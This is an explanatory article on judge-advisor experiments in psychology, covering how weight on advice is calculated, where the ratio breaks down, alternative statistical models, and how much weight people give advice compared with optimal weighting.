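# The judge-advisor system: how people weight advice, and what the advisor's identity and reasons change

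## How a judge-advisor experiment works

In a judge-advisor system, one person, the judge, receives advice and then makes the decision alone. The advisor, which may be a person, a group or a computer program, supplies an estimate, a recommendation or other information. A patient weighing a doctor's opinion is a judge, and so is someone who asks a friend about a restaurant. The judge need not outrank the advisor. Psychologists and management researchers study such systems with a short experiment in which a person answers a question, sees the advisor's answer, and answers again. How far the second answer moves towards the advice shows how much the advice counted.

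Participants in a judge-advisor system don't have to agree with each other, unlike the members of a jury or committee, who share responsibility for the outcome and talk until they reach a joint answer. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* because they thought that research on such groups explained little about advice. Research on people who decide alone explained no more, since it left out other people.

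Advice also differs from persuasion, Tzioti (2010) argues in *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*. A salesperson who praises a dress wants a sale, whereas a friend who calls it unflattering is giving an opinion the buyer wanted. Tzioti expects people to treat the same words differently in the two settings. The distinction makes sense in everyday life but fits the laboratory less well, because the judge there usually gets advice without asking for it.

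### One trial from start to finish

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes an experiment with the usual steps. Thirty undergraduates, each working alone at a computer, answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events from the last 300 years, such as "In what year was the Suez Canal first opened for use?" For each question, the student typed a best estimate (1905 in Yaniv's example), called the initial estimate, and added a low and a high estimate far enough apart to contain the true year with 95% probability. The students learned that there would be a second round only after they had answered all fifteen questions.

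In the second round the Suez question came back with two new lines under it. The first repeated the student's own answer, 1905. The other gave the best estimate of "advisor K", which was 1830. Below them was a blank for the final estimate, and the student could put anything there: 1905 again, 1830, or some year in between. A student who typed 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years between the two numbers. That share, about 0.27, is the weight on advice. (The canal opened in 1869, so the truth lay between the student's answer and K's. The students never saw the correct answers.)

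The students received course credit or a flat fee of 12 Israeli shekels, plus a bonus of one shekel (about 30 US cents at the time) for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. They therefore had a reason to use K's number as well as they could, and no financial reason to stand by their first answer or to please K.

Researchers need the initial estimate to tell whether a judge whose final answer was 1885 had been moved by the advice or had thought 1885 all along. The advice on each question came from a different person, identified by a letter such as K, so the students had no chance to form a view of any one advisor.

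More recent versions run online but otherwise change little. In the thesis chapter *General method*, Jaquiery recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants practised the task alone and then with advice before starting the main trials, and most finished within half an hour. The advisor was shown as a blank portrait with a number under it, and a computer generated its advice.

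### Where the design came from

According to Tzioti, Brehmer and Hagafors published the first paper on advice taking in 1986. They were interested in staff work, in which a person in charge has to combine the judgments of several experts.

Sniezek and Buckley named the design nine years later, and they used real participants as both advisors and judges. Their judges chose between answers instead of estimating a quantity, and the researchers counted how often a judge's choice matched the advice. They varied whether the judge formed an opinion before hearing from the advisors. Judges who had far too little information of their own, and so had to depend almost entirely on the advisors' recommendations, became overconfident in their decisions.

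Forming an opinion first may make judges less accurate. In a later test, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in an orange. Some judges could form an opinion of their own, while others could not and had only other people's estimates to work from. The judges without an opinion were more accurate. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns how sure judges feel rather than how close they come to the truth. Together, the two findings show that the initial estimate is more than a neutral baseline, since asking for it may change what the judge does next.

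In Harvey and Fischer's 1997 study, judges learned to predict a quantity from a set of cues, made an estimate, saw an advisor's recommendation and estimated again. On average, they shifted about 20 to 30% of the way towards the advice. Because the estimates were numerical, the researchers could measure these partial shifts, which they would have missed by only counting matching choices. In *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, Treffenstädt (2017) refers readers to Harvey and Fischer's paper for the formula behind the weight on advice.

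### Design choices and what each allows

**Real or constructed advice.** For each question, the computer drew advisor K's answer from 50 genuine estimates that respondents had given in an earlier study. Genuine advice contains the errors that real peers make, so Yaniv could test whether using it improved accuracy. It did, and the mean error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. However, genuine advice gives the experimenter less control. For a second study, Yaniv wanted advice at three distances from the judge's own answer, so the computer sorted 120 genuine estimates by distance and picked the one at the 20th, 55th or 90th percentile. This advice lay on average 24, 50 or 94 years away, but Yaniv could not set the exact distance or decide whether the advice lay in the direction of the correct answer.

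In a third study, Yaniv made up the advice by adding a set number of years to the judge's initial estimate or subtracting it. Near advice was 15 to 20 years away, intermediate advice 40 to 45, and far advice 70 to 75. Half of the advice was towards the true answer and half away from it. This method controlled the distance and direction of the advice, but the advice contained no knowledge, and the judges' mean error hardly changed (65.6 years before advice, 63.4 after). This result isn't evidence that advice fails to help, because made-up advice can show how judges react to advice but not how much real advice improves their estimates.

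Constructed advice need not be empty, though. In one of Jaquiery's tasks, which also asked for the dates of events, accurate advisors gave answers scattered around the correct year, while agreeable advisors gave answers scattered around the judge's own estimate. Accuracy and agreement are hard to separate among real people, because a judge who is usually right will usually agree with an accurate advisor. Occasionally an advisor also gave advice that was close to neither the correct year nor the judge's estimate. Jaquiery could use these trials to compare the influence of two advisors without differences in their advice affecting the comparison.

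With one advisor, the calculation is simple because the judge has only one number to move towards. With several, researchers can study what judges do when advisors disagree, and whether larger groups of advisors have more influence. Larger groups seem to have less influence than they should. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report from earlier experiments that judges gave the other opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. Fewer than 6% of the studies pooled in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) examined the effect of several pieces of advice.

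**Imposed or optional advice.** Most experimenters show the advice to every judge, for a good statistical reason. People who choose to ask for advice are probably less sure of themselves than people who don't, so a researcher who measured only the askers would mistake the effect of their uncertainty for the effect of the advice. But people outside the laboratory do choose, and Ache (2017), in *Returning advice taking to the wild*, objects that the field has studied how people weight advice while neglecting how they look for it. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, added a phase in which judges could view as many other people's estimates as they liked before revising their own. Judges continued sampling more often when the advice was far from their own estimate, and they gave more weight to advice that a larger sample supported.

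Ache found in a simulation that putting a low weight on each piece of advice gave more accurate answers than equal weighting when the judge updates several times in sequence. A judge who looks stubborn in a one-shot experiment may therefore be following a habit that works when more advice will follow.

In some experiments, judges choose their advisor rather than how much advice they get. Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments in which judges first got to know advisors who differed in accuracy, in how often they agreed with the judge, or both, and then picked who would advise them.

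Experiments differ in whether judges learn the right answers. The weight judges give an advisor reflects what they believed beforehand, how sure they are of themselves, and what the experimenter has told them about the advisor. If they learn the answers, it can also reflect the advisor's track record. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2021) tests the hypothesis that people can learn how accurate an advisor is without feedback, by noticing whether the advisor agrees with them on the questions where they feel sure. The experiments supported this for advisors whose judgments were independent of the judge's. So judges can learn about an advisor they meet repeatedly even when the answers are withheld, unless something else prevents it, as Yaniv's changing letters do.

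Repeated trials can also teach judges about the task. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that advice improves judges' initial estimates on later trials. An experimenter who compares only the initial and final estimates on the same question misses this benefit.

*Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) divides the tasks into judgments, where the judge estimates something such as a product's sales or the probability of an event, and choices, where the judge picks from a list of answers. A judge can move a numerical estimate or a probability part of the way towards the advice. Comparing the judge's probability before the advice (the prior) with the one after it (the posterior) can also show a change in belief even when the favoured answer stays the same. A choice either matches the advice or doesn't, and a match is little evidence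 that the advice had an effect if the judge would have picked that answer anyway.

Researchers who use choices can recover some of the detail by also asking judges how confident they are. In another of Jaquiery's tasks, two boxes filled with dots appeared for 300 milliseconds. The judge marked a point on a bar, left or right to show which box had more dots and further from the middle to show greater confidence. The judge then saw which side the advisor favoured and marked the bar again. The software kept adjusting the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71% of the time, which meant that differences in confidence between judges did not simply reflect differences in accuracy. A session can include many such trials. But people rarely seek advice about dots, and Jaquiery concedes that participants may merely have learned to associate the advice with the picture, without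 trusting anybody.

### Inputs, process and output

*Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) sorts all these variables into inputs, process and output. The individual-level inputs are the judge's opinion and confidence before the advice, and what the judge knows about the advisor. The inputs at the level of the judge-advisor system are the number of advisors and whether the advice is optional. The environmental inputs are the type of task and the rewards, including whether any money depends on accuracy. The process is the contact between judge and advisor, which ranges from meeting in person to complete anonymity. The output is the weight the judge gives the advice, and the judge's accuracy and confidence afterwards.

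Researchers have studied some parts of this scheme much more than others. Bailey and colleagues used it to organise their meta-analysis but had to leave out the process part because the studies varied too little. In 111 of their 129 samples, judges dealt with advisors through a computer, and in 12 they did so in writing. Two samples used the telephone, two met face to face, one used a webcam, and for one the form of contact was unknown. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the typical laboratory study, judge and advisor are strangers with no future relationship, the decision takes minutes, and often nothing more than a small payment is at stake.

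Experimenters keep the advisor anonymous partly to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the person giving it. But anonymity also removes things that may matter a good deal when the advisor is a colleague or a doctor, such as the risk of offending them by ignoring their advice. Treffenstädt notes that the advisor in many studies is only a series of numbers, and that even real participants in the role usually wrote down their advice and could not respond to what the judge did with it.

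In field research on organisations, by contrast, Kämmer and colleagues found that managers usually know their advisors and that their decisions can take months. But these studies mostly rely on surveys, interviews, archives and managers' memories of the advice they sought. Because the researchers do not control who receives which advice, it is much harder to tell whether the advice changed the decision.

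## How weight on advice is calculated, and where the measure fails

Written as a formula, weight on advice (WOA) is

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In the Suez example, the shift was 1885 − 1905 = −20 years and the distance was 1830 − 1905 = −75 years, so the weight on advice was −20/−75, or about 0.27. A student who kept 1905 would score 0, one who adopted K's 1830 would score 1, and one who moved halfway would score 0.5.

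Rearranging the formula shows why researchers call the result a weight:

final estimate = WOA × advice + (1 − WOA) × initial estimate

The answer 1885 equals 27% of K's number plus 73% of the student's own. An equation like this holds for any final answer, so it isn't evidence that the student mixed the two numbers. A student who forgot about K, remembered something about nineteenth-century Egypt and typed 1885 would also score 0.27.

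The weight is a ratio with no units, so Bailey and colleagues could pool experiments on quite different kinds of estimate. But it does not show how far a judge moved in absolute terms. A judge who moves 6 years towards advice 18 years away has a weight of 0.33, while a judge who moves 18 years towards advice 72 years away has a weight of only 0.25, despite moving three times as far.

The formula also leaves out the true answer. The canal opened in 1869, so a student who ignored K would have been wrong by 36 years and a student who adopted K's answer by 39. Their errors differ by only three years, although their weights are 0 and 1, the two ends of the ordinary range.

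### The formula for probabilities

When judges choose from a list of answers, researchers can calculate the weight from stated probabilities. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, asked students how probable each of the four options of a multiple-choice question was, before and after they saw which option an advisor recommended. The weight then depends only on the probability of the recommended option:

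WOA = (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior)

This is the first formula with 1 in place of the advice, as if the advisor had been completely certain. A judge who goes from 25% to 50% has covered 25 of the 75 points that were left, and scores 0.33. A judge who goes from 99% to 100% has covered the only point that was left, and scores 1, the same as a judge who goes from 25% to 100%.

Real advisors are sometimes wrong, which makes the top of this scale hard to interpret. Suppose a judge has no idea which of the four options is correct and knows that the advisor is right 70% of the time. The judge should raise their confidence in the advisor's choice from 25% to 70%, which gives a weight of 45/75, or 0.6. This judge has used the advice perfectly, even though a weight below 1 looks like discounting.

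The weight also depends on the judge's initial estimate. Suppose the advice is strong enough to triple the odds of the recommended option. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a judge at 25% should then move to 50%, a judge at 50% to 75%, and a judge at 90% to about 96%. Their weights are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.64. All three treated the advice as equally strong evidence, but the judge who already agreed with it most has the highest weight. An experimenter who compares two groups with different initial estimates could therefore find a difference in weight even if both groups regard the advisor the same way.

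If the advisor also states a probability, the researcher can use the first formula again. *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) gives the example of a baseball fan who puts a team's chance of making the playoffs at 75%, hears an estimate of 10% from someone else, and settles on 25%. The fan has moved 50 of the 65 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.77. A researcher who knew only that the advisor expected the team to miss the playoffs would have to enter the advice as 0%, which would lower the weight to 0.67.

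### Trials that break the ratio

The first formula gives sensible values only when the advice is some distance from the judge's initial estimate and the final estimate lies between the two. In each row below, the initial estimate is 1905.

| Advice | Final estimate | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 1900 | −5/0, undefined |
| 1906 | 1910 | 5 |
| 1830 | 1820 | 1.13 |
| 1830 | 1920 | −0.20 |

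Weight on advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers usually drop these trials. *Belief Revision and Delusions* (Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues, 2012) tested whether delusional patients resist changing beliefs of every kind, using a version of Yaniv's history task with 30 patients with schizophrenia and 30 people without psychiatric problems. The researchers excluded the 2.33% of answers that matched the advice. The loss is small but probably not random, since two people are most likely to name the same year when both know it.

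Advice that agrees with a judge's estimate can also make the judge more confident in it without changing it. Kaliuzhna and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a five-point scale. After advice, the average rose from 2.20 to 2.60 in the comparison group and from 2.12 to 2.87 among the patients. Weight on advice doesn't measure changes in confidence on any trial, whether or not the advice matches the judge's estimate.

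Close advice is a worse problem than identical advice, because the formula still produces a number. The judge in the second row may have added five years after rethinking the canal's date, hardly noticing that the advisor had said 1906, but the formula gives a weight of 5. If the judge's other nine weights are all 0.3, this one trial raises the average from 0.3 to 0.77. And when advice is one year away, a judge who answers in whole years can only score 0 or 1 without going outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. A researcher can leave out trials with close advice or use the median, but leaving them out again removes the cases in which judge and advisor nearly agreed.

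The judge in the third row moved past the advice. This can be reasonable, since the advice might remind someone that the canal belongs to an earlier period than they had thought, and they might then decide that even the advisor's date is too late. But a weight above 1 can't be the advice's share in a mixture of two estimates, so researchers often reset it to 1 or exclude the trial.

The judge in the last row moved away from the advice. Yaniv describes the weight as well defined only when the final estimate falls between the initial estimate and the advice. This happened in over 95% of cases in the first study, so the final estimate fell outside that range in at most 22 of the 450 trials.

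Researchers usually reset negative weights to zero, which raises the average. A judge who ignores the advice may still fail to reproduce the first answer exactly, drifting slightly towards the advice on half the questions and slightly away from it on the other half. The weights on four questions might be 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which correctly average 0. Resetting the negative weights to zero raises the average to 0.1, and dropping them or ignoring their minus signs raises it to 0.2, so all three methods make the judge appear to have used the advice.

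With estimates, resetting negative weights to 0 raises the average and resetting overshoots to 1 lowers it, so the two corrections partly offset each other. With Zhang's formula they can't, because nobody can go above 100% and so there are no overshoots to reset. Negative weights can also be enormous. A judge who falls from 90% to 80% on the recommended answer scores −1, and a judge who falls from 99% to 50% scores −49. Zhang reset 166 negative weights to zero, or 5.87% of 2,828 answers, and got a mean of 0.367. How much the reset raised the mean depends on how negative those weights were. If they averaged −0.5, the mean would otherwise have been about 0.34, and the correction hardly matters. A few weights near −49 would have made the mean much lower. Such extreme values are a good reason for the reset, but they also suggest that the ratio is a poor measure of what those judges did.

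### What an average conceals

Even when every trial gives a usable weight, the mean can be a poor guide to individual responses. The average weight in Yaniv's first study was 0.27, a move of about a quarter of the way towards the advice. When Yaniv rounded the 450 weights to one decimal place, 58% were low (0 to 0.3), 20% were medium (0.4 to 0.6) and 22% were high (0.7 to 1), meaning the student moved most or all of the way to the advisor's answer.

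The group mean did reflect a widespread preference among the students for their own answers, since 28 of the 30 had a personal mean below 0.5. But a personal mean has the same weakness as a group mean, because it doesn't show whether the student took a little of every piece of advice or all of some pieces and none of the rest.

Suppose ten students get the Suez question with K's advice, and seven keep 1905 while three switch to 1830. Ten other students all move 30% of the way to the advice and finish at about 1882. Both groups have a mean weight of 0.3, even though only the students in the second group compromised. The second group is also more accurate, with an average error of about 13 years compared with 37 in the first.

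As *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains, Soll and Larrick observed in 2009 that reporting only the mean weight makes it look as if participants formed a weighted average, when they may have used a mixture of strategies. Plots of the weights typically have three peaks, at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, found all three peaks in data from each of three earlier studies, on algorithmic advice, forecasting and the distances between European capitals.

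The peak at 0 makes the mean much lower. If judges refuse the advice on 40% of questions and split the difference evenly on the other 60%, their mean weight is 0.3. These judges treat the advice as equal to their own estimate whenever they use it, but a reader who saw only the mean would conclude that they trust themselves more than twice as much as the advisor. Someone who wanted them to take more advice might then encourage larger adjustments, when the judges need to refuse advice less often.

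### Separating refusal from compromise

Himmelstein's dual-hurdle model divides the judge's response into two stages. In the first, the judge declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. In the second, only a judge who chose to compromise decides how far to move. The name comes from statistical hurdle models, in which an outcome has to clear a yes-or-no hurdle before it can take a value on a continuous scale. Himmelstein's model has two hurdles, at weights of 0 and 1.

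If *d* is the probability of declining, *a* the probability of adopting and *m* the average weight among compromises, then

mean WOA = *a* + (1 − *d* − *a*) × *m*

The students who either stayed or switched have *d* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3. Those who always moved 30% of the way have *d* = 0, *a* = 0 and *m* = 0.3. The judges who refused on 40% of questions have *d* = 0.4, *a* = 0 and *m* = 0.5. All three groups have an average weight on advice of 0.3, but their parameters in the model differ.

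Himmelstein and Budescu estimate these quantities with one regression for the three-way choice and another for the size of the compromise. The second assumes that the weights follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Anything that differs between trials, such as the advisor's competence, can affect the two stages separately. In the data on European capitals, judges gave little weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate. In the model, this was because they refused such advice more often, not because they made smaller compromises.

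Himmelstein and Budescu call the first stage low-effort and the second high-effort, but this is an interpretation, because the weights don't measure effort. A judge might think hard about the advice, find it worthless and repeat their first answer. Rounding can also be mistaken for refusal. Someone who guesses that two cities are 1,500 km apart and is told 1,520 might agree completely and still say 1,500, because they think only in round numbers. This could explain some of the refusals when the advice is close to the first answer.

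In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the dual-hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people adopted advice outright fairly rarely. This partly supports using the mean, since a typical judge does usually move part of the way. But both studies and participants varied a great deal, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised. Two experiments with the same mean of 0.3 could therefore reflect different behaviour.

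The model takes the weights as input and accepts only values from 0 to 1, so the researcher still has to decide how to handle overshoots, movements away from the advice, and advice that matches the initial estimate.

### Estimating the weight by regression

Rebholz (2023), working with Biella and Hütter, proposed a different repair in *Novel Insights Into the Wisdom of Crowds by Process-Consistent Modeling*. Instead of calculating a weight for each trial and averaging the results, the researcher estimates the weight from all the trials together:

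final estimate = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × initial estimate + error

This resembles the rearranged formula, but the error term makes a large difference. It lets the regression account for random variation in the final answer, which the ratio counts as a response to the advice.

The simplest case, with one weight for all trials, shows how this helps. The usual least-squares method multiplies each trial's shift by its distance, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared distances. Suppose the advice on one question is 1 year away and the judge moves 5 years in its direction, overshooting it. On another question, the advice is 75 years away and the judge moves 20 years towards it. The two ratios are 5 and 0.27, which gives an absurd average of 2.63. The regression gives (1 × 5 + 75 × 20) / (1² + 75²) = 1,505 / 5,626, or 0.27. The trial with close advice hardly counts, because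 it contains little information about the judge's willingness to move. When the advice equals the initial estimate, the trial adds nothing to either sum. Overshoots and movements away from the advice can stay in the data as they are.

Rebholz's full model is a mixed-effects model, in which each judge and each question has its own deviation from the average weight. The weight can also depend on factors such as the judge's expertise or the advisor label. The model can include several advisors, each with a separate weight, and the judge's initial estimate gets the remaining weight. A single ratio can't handle several advisors because it has only one distance to divide by. Rebholz applied the extended version to an experiment in which judges saw three pieces of advice at once.

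Because distant advice counts for more in the regression, the estimate is closer to the weight judges give such advice. If a judge moves 10 of 20 years on one question and 16 of 80 on another, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.2 and their average is 0.35, but the simple regression gives 0.22. A researcher can address this by letting the weight vary with distance. The regression also doesn't distinguish judges who choose one estimate from judges who compromise. If the advice were equally distant for everyone, the students who stayed or switched would again get the same 0.3 as the students who all moved 30% of the way. The regression avoids dividing by small distances, while the other method separates strategies that the mean combines, so a researcher can use both.

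The choice between the regression and the dual-hurdle model can affect the conclusion. Rebholz and Himmelstein both reanalysed data from a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, who compared the same advice when it was attributed to an algorithm and when it was attributed to a person. In the regression, laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm and experts made no distinction. In the dual-hurdle model, both groups were more likely to adopt the advice outright when it was attributed to an algorithm. These results are compatible, because experts might adopt an algorithm's answer more often without giving it more weight overall, for example if they mostly adopted answers close to their own, which count for little in the regression.

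### Does asking for an initial estimate change the answer?

In a standard judge-advisor experiment, all these methods need the judge's initial estimate, but asking for it may change what the judge does next. Psychologists call this measurement reactivity, and it also affects research on other topics. Himmelstein and Budescu cite a suicide-prevention trial in which the untreated control group improved on a questionnaire about attitudes to suicide, apparently because they had already filled it in once. When researchers left out part of the first questionnaire and estimated the missing answers statistically, the control group's improvement disappeared.

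In a judge-advisor experiment, asking people for an initial estimate might make them more attached to it than they would otherwise be. The procedure often reinforces this attachment by reminding them of the estimate. Yaniv's computer displayed each student's earlier estimate above the advice, and Kaliuzhna and colleagues had participants copy theirs by hand into a second booklet. Outside an experiment, someone who asks a friend how many calories are in a burger may never have had a number in mind.

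Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) tested whether asking judges for an initial estimate affects their final answers by leaving out that question for some of them. Those judges tended to end up on the far side of the advice, as if they had started from it and adjusted away from it. Judges who had given an initial estimate showed no such pattern. However, comparing final answers can't show how much weight the advice received, because without an initial estimate there is no shift to measure.

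Himmelstein and Budescu's solution is to fill in the missing estimates. They asked people to estimate the calories in 40 meals from pictures by Blue Apron, a recipe-kit company. One group of 196 gave an initial and a final estimate for every meal. A second group of 148 gave initial estimates for some meals but saw the advice straight away for the others. A third group of 52 never gave initial estimates, as a check on the second. The first group's answers show how a person's estimates for some meals predict their estimates for others. For example, someone who guesses high on the pasta and the steak will probably guess high on the curry. The researchers could then work out roughly what initial estimates each person in the second group would have given for the remaining meals.

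Who skipped which question was random, so the people with missing estimates should not differ systematically from the rest, which justifies filling the gaps. Himmelstein and Budescu estimated the missing numbers and the weights in a single model, so that uncertainty about the numbers carried over into the weights. They also had to change the dual-hurdle model, because an estimated starting point is never exactly right, and even a judge who ignored the advice would give a final answer slightly different from it. In the revised model, a refusal is a final answer near the estimated starting point rather than equal to it.

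They tested the method on simulated judges whose true weights they knew. Refusals made up nearly half of the responses in some simulations, as can happen in ordinary experiments, and only about 2.5% in others. After deleting some of the initial estimates and filling them in again, they could recover the population averages.

Himmelstein (2023), in *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief*, reports that real judges who hadn't stated an initial estimate of the calories changed their minds more often and gave the advice more weight than those who had. They did not seem anchored to a number of their own. If this holds for other tasks, some of the egocentric discounting in the standard experiment comes from asking for an initial estimate, and a mean weight like 0.27 understates how much people use advice when they haven't had to commit to an answer first.

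The result seems to conflict with Rader's, since pushing away from the advice is the opposite of welcoming it. A plausible explanation, which Himmelstein and Budescu offer only as a possibility, is that people in Rader's tasks thought they knew something useful, whereas few people think they know much about calories.

The method measures the shift from the estimate a judge would have given if asked. If judges form that estimate only when asked, a judge who wasn't asked had no number to shift from. The weight is still useful for comparing the two procedures, but it is less clear that it describes a change of mind.

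Results differed again when Himmelstein asked people for probability forecasts of baseball games. Asking first for their own estimate still had a clear effect, but the dual-hurdle account of declining, adopting and compromising fitted the answers poorly. *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2026) reports that omitting this question from a probability forecasting task led to a hidden confirmation bias, a tendency to favour what one already believes, and made judges less accurate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had found the reverse for quantities such as calories, where judges with no opinion of their own did better. Researchers therefore can't correct the standard experiment by dropping its first question. Stating an estimate seems to make people hold on to it when judging calories, but in forecasting it may stop their existing opinion from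 distorting how they use the advice.

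## How much weight people give advice, and how much they should

On average, people move about two fifths of the way towards the advice they receive. Bailey and colleagues combined 346 mean weights from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 participants, and got a pooled weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Their search for studies ended in early 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so none of the advice came from it.

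The interval is narrow because it describes the overall average. Single experiments vary much more. Bailey and colleagues attribute less than 1% of the variation to chance differences between samples, and the rest to real differences between studies or between conditions of the same study. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.16. If they follow a bell curve, the mean weight in 95% of conditions lies between roughly 0.07 and 0.71, so Yaniv's 0.27 is an ordinary result. Part of the variation comes from how researchers describe the advisor. The mean weight is 0.32 when the description suggests poor advice and 0.48 when it suggests good advice.

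The true average may be lower than 0.39. Without publication bias, small studies' results should scatter evenly around the average from large studies. Here they did not (p = 0.012 on Egger's test, a standard check), and a common correction added eight apparently missing studies, all with weights below the average. Bailey and colleagues conclude that people may discount advice even more than the literature suggests. But small studies may have used different tasks or advisors, which could produce the same pattern. It is also hard to see why journals would have rejected studies that found low weights when discounting was the field's best-known finding.

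The meta-analysis found no effect of the judges' age, their gender or the individualism of their culture. It had little evidence about the young and the old, since only two studies had participants under 18 and only one had participants over 65. In the latter study, which asked about rental prices, older adults (mean age 72) gave the advice a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for students. The test for gender was also weak, because it compared samples with different proportions of women instead of comparing women with men. If women gave advice a weight of 0.45 and men 0.35, a sample that was 70% female would differ from one that was 50% female by only 0.02.

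When researchers described the advisor neutrally, for example as another participant, the weight judges gave advice depended on the kind of question. They moved 35% of the way toward the advice on objective questions, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of a service. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may see matters of opinion as settled by consensus, or may feel that they know less than the advisor. However, the second group combines stock forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong, with ratings, which never do, so nobody can say whether 55% is too much or too little for a rating. Yaniv makes a similar point about films and restaurants, where people are entitled to different tastes.

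For quantities that have a true value, Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational weight for advice and read a weight of 0.39 as evidence of egocentric discounting. Whether 0.5 is the right standard depends on why averaging works and on how accurate the judge and the advisor are.

### Why averaging helps

In the Suez example, the student's guess of 1905 was 36 years too late and K's guess of 1830 was 39 years too early. These errors were in opposite directions and almost cancelled, so the average of the two guesses, 1867.5, is a year and a half from the true date of 1869.

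The two estimates fall on different sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. The error of the average is then half the difference between the two errors, (39 − 36)/2 = 1.5 years. Picking one of the two dates at random would give an average error of 37.5 years.

Suppose K had said 1925 instead. Both dates would be too late, by 36 and 56 years, and their average of 1915 would be too late by 46. Picking one of the two dates at random would also give an average error of 46 years, so averaging would do no better or worse. Averaging still helps if large errors matter disproportionately. The squared error of the average is 46² = 2,116, whereas picking at random gives an average squared error of 2,216.

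Averaging can be worse than using the better of the two estimates. A student who said 1870 and averaged it with K's 1830 would get 1850, increasing the error from one year to 19. That student should have ignored K, but had no way of knowing that. When two estimates bracket the truth, their average is more accurate than either only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

If two people make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low, their estimates should bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low, on half of all questions. Bracketing is less common when people share information or assumptions, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. With bell-shaped errors that have a correlation of 0.5, it happens on only a third of questions. This is why *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, a chapter on when groups outperform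 individuals, emphasises independent errors. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Soll gives the same reason for choosing people with different training and information, and says that going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50. A judge with a single advisor can therefore get a good part of the benefit of a crowd.

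In Larrick and Soll's experiments, participants commonly believed that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average person. For absolute errors, this is true only when the two estimates never fall on opposite sides of the truth. The mistake became less common when the estimates fell on opposite sides more often, or when the researchers made this easier to see.

### The optimal weight

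Averaging gives the advice a weight of 0.5. To find the best weight for a particular pair, assume that neither person's estimates are biased upwards or downwards. Let s_j and s_a be the standard deviations of the judge's and the advisor's errors, and let r be the correlation between those errors. If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the final error is (1 − *w*) times the judge's error plus *w* times the advisor's, and its variance is

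(1 − *w*)²·s_j² + *w*²·s_a² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)·r·s_j·s_a

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest mean squared error:

optimal weight = (s_j² − r·s_j·s_a) / (s_j² + s_a² − 2r·s_j·s_a)

The formula comes from economic forecasting. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces it to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts. The table applies the formula to several judges and advisors. The typical error in the table is the standard deviation of the final error.

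| s_j | s_a | r | Optimal weight | Typical error at that weight | Typical error when averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Two equally accurate people should average their estimates however correlated their errors are, although a higher correlation reduces the benefit. If the judge's errors are twice as large as the advisor's and the errors are independent, the advice should get a weight of 0.8. The judge's own estimate should still get the remaining 0.2, because it contains some information that the advisor lacks.

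With a correlation of 0.5, the same judge should adopt the advice completely, despite knowing something too. With these numbers, the judge's error behaves like the advisor's error plus extra noise, as if the judge had heard the advisor's answer and misremembered it. Combining the judge's own estimate with the advice can therefore only make the result less accurate than the advice alone. At still higher correlations, the formula gives weights above 1, which would mean moving past the advice.

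A weight of 0.5 is therefore right only when judge and advisor are equally able. A mean of 0.39 would be optimal for judges whose advisors made independent errors about 25% larger than their own. But many experiments draw judges and advisors from the same population. Some judges should then give their advisor 0.2 and others 0.8, but the optimal weights should average 0.5 across the group. A low group mean in such an experiment is good evidence of discounting, though it doesn't prove that any particular judge gave too little weight. When the advisor is an expert or a novice, it is better to calculate the optimal weight from both people's accuracy than to use 0.5. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* does this with a Bayesian model and finds that people's weights were still mostly too low.

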